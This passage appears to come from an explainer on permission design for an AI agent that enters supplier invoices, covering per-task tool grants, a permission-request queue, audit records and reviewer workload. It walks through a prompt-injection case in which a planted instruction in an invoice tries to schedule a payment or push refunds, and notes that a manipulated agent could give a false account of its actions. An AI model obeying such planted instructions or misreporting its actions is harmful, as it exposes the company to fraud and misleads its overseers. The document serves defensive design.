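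Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to schedule a payment. The gateway blocks the call because this task's grant doesn't include `schedule_payment`, even though the standing limit does. The grant reduces the blast radius from two of the company's eight high-risk tools to one. An attacker could still get a false $4,900 entry posted for an approved supplier, and the person who approves entries would have to catch it.

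In June, a supplier sends an invoice in euros, and the agent needs a currency converter that isn't on its standing list of permitted tools. An agent can't request a tool it has no information about, so the company provides a `request_permission` tool that only adds a message to a queue. The agent submits a request and stops, and a clerk finishes the invoice.

The record of a request needs enough detail for someone to judge the request later. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite a study that found existing agent logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. They recommend recording the time, the responsible person, the permissions in force, the source of the content the agent had read, and how often the agent has used each approval. The software around the agent should write this record, because a manipulated agent could give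 a false account.

At the end of the week, the queue holds 14 requests for the currency converter, from nine suppliers' invoices, and seven for `issue_refund`, all from one sender's invoices. A rule that permits any tool with more than five requests would approve both. The administrator adds only the converter to the standing list and to the invoice-entry task, starting with the next run, and investigates the sender.

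The design also makes stale grants less dangerous. If the company moves its payments to another system, it no longer runs the payment task, so no run receives `schedule_payment` even though the tool stays on the standing list. After a quarter without a payment task, the administrator can remove the tool from the list. `close_quarter` also goes unused for months, but the finance calendar shows that it is still needed.

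Before adopting a new model, the company replays requests for all three tasks in a sandbox, including requests from a quarter-end. If the model needs another tool, the request for that tool goes into the same queue, and the standing limit doesn't change until someone approves it.

The amount of human work depends mainly on how often agents need something new. In the earlier estimate, a fleet with 400 runs a day used about six new permissions daily. At five minutes per decision, reviewing them would take half an hour a day, and this should decrease as the list fills up. If the company instead approved access run by run at MiniScope's simulated rates, the work would take one to four hours a day, even if each prompt took only one minute.
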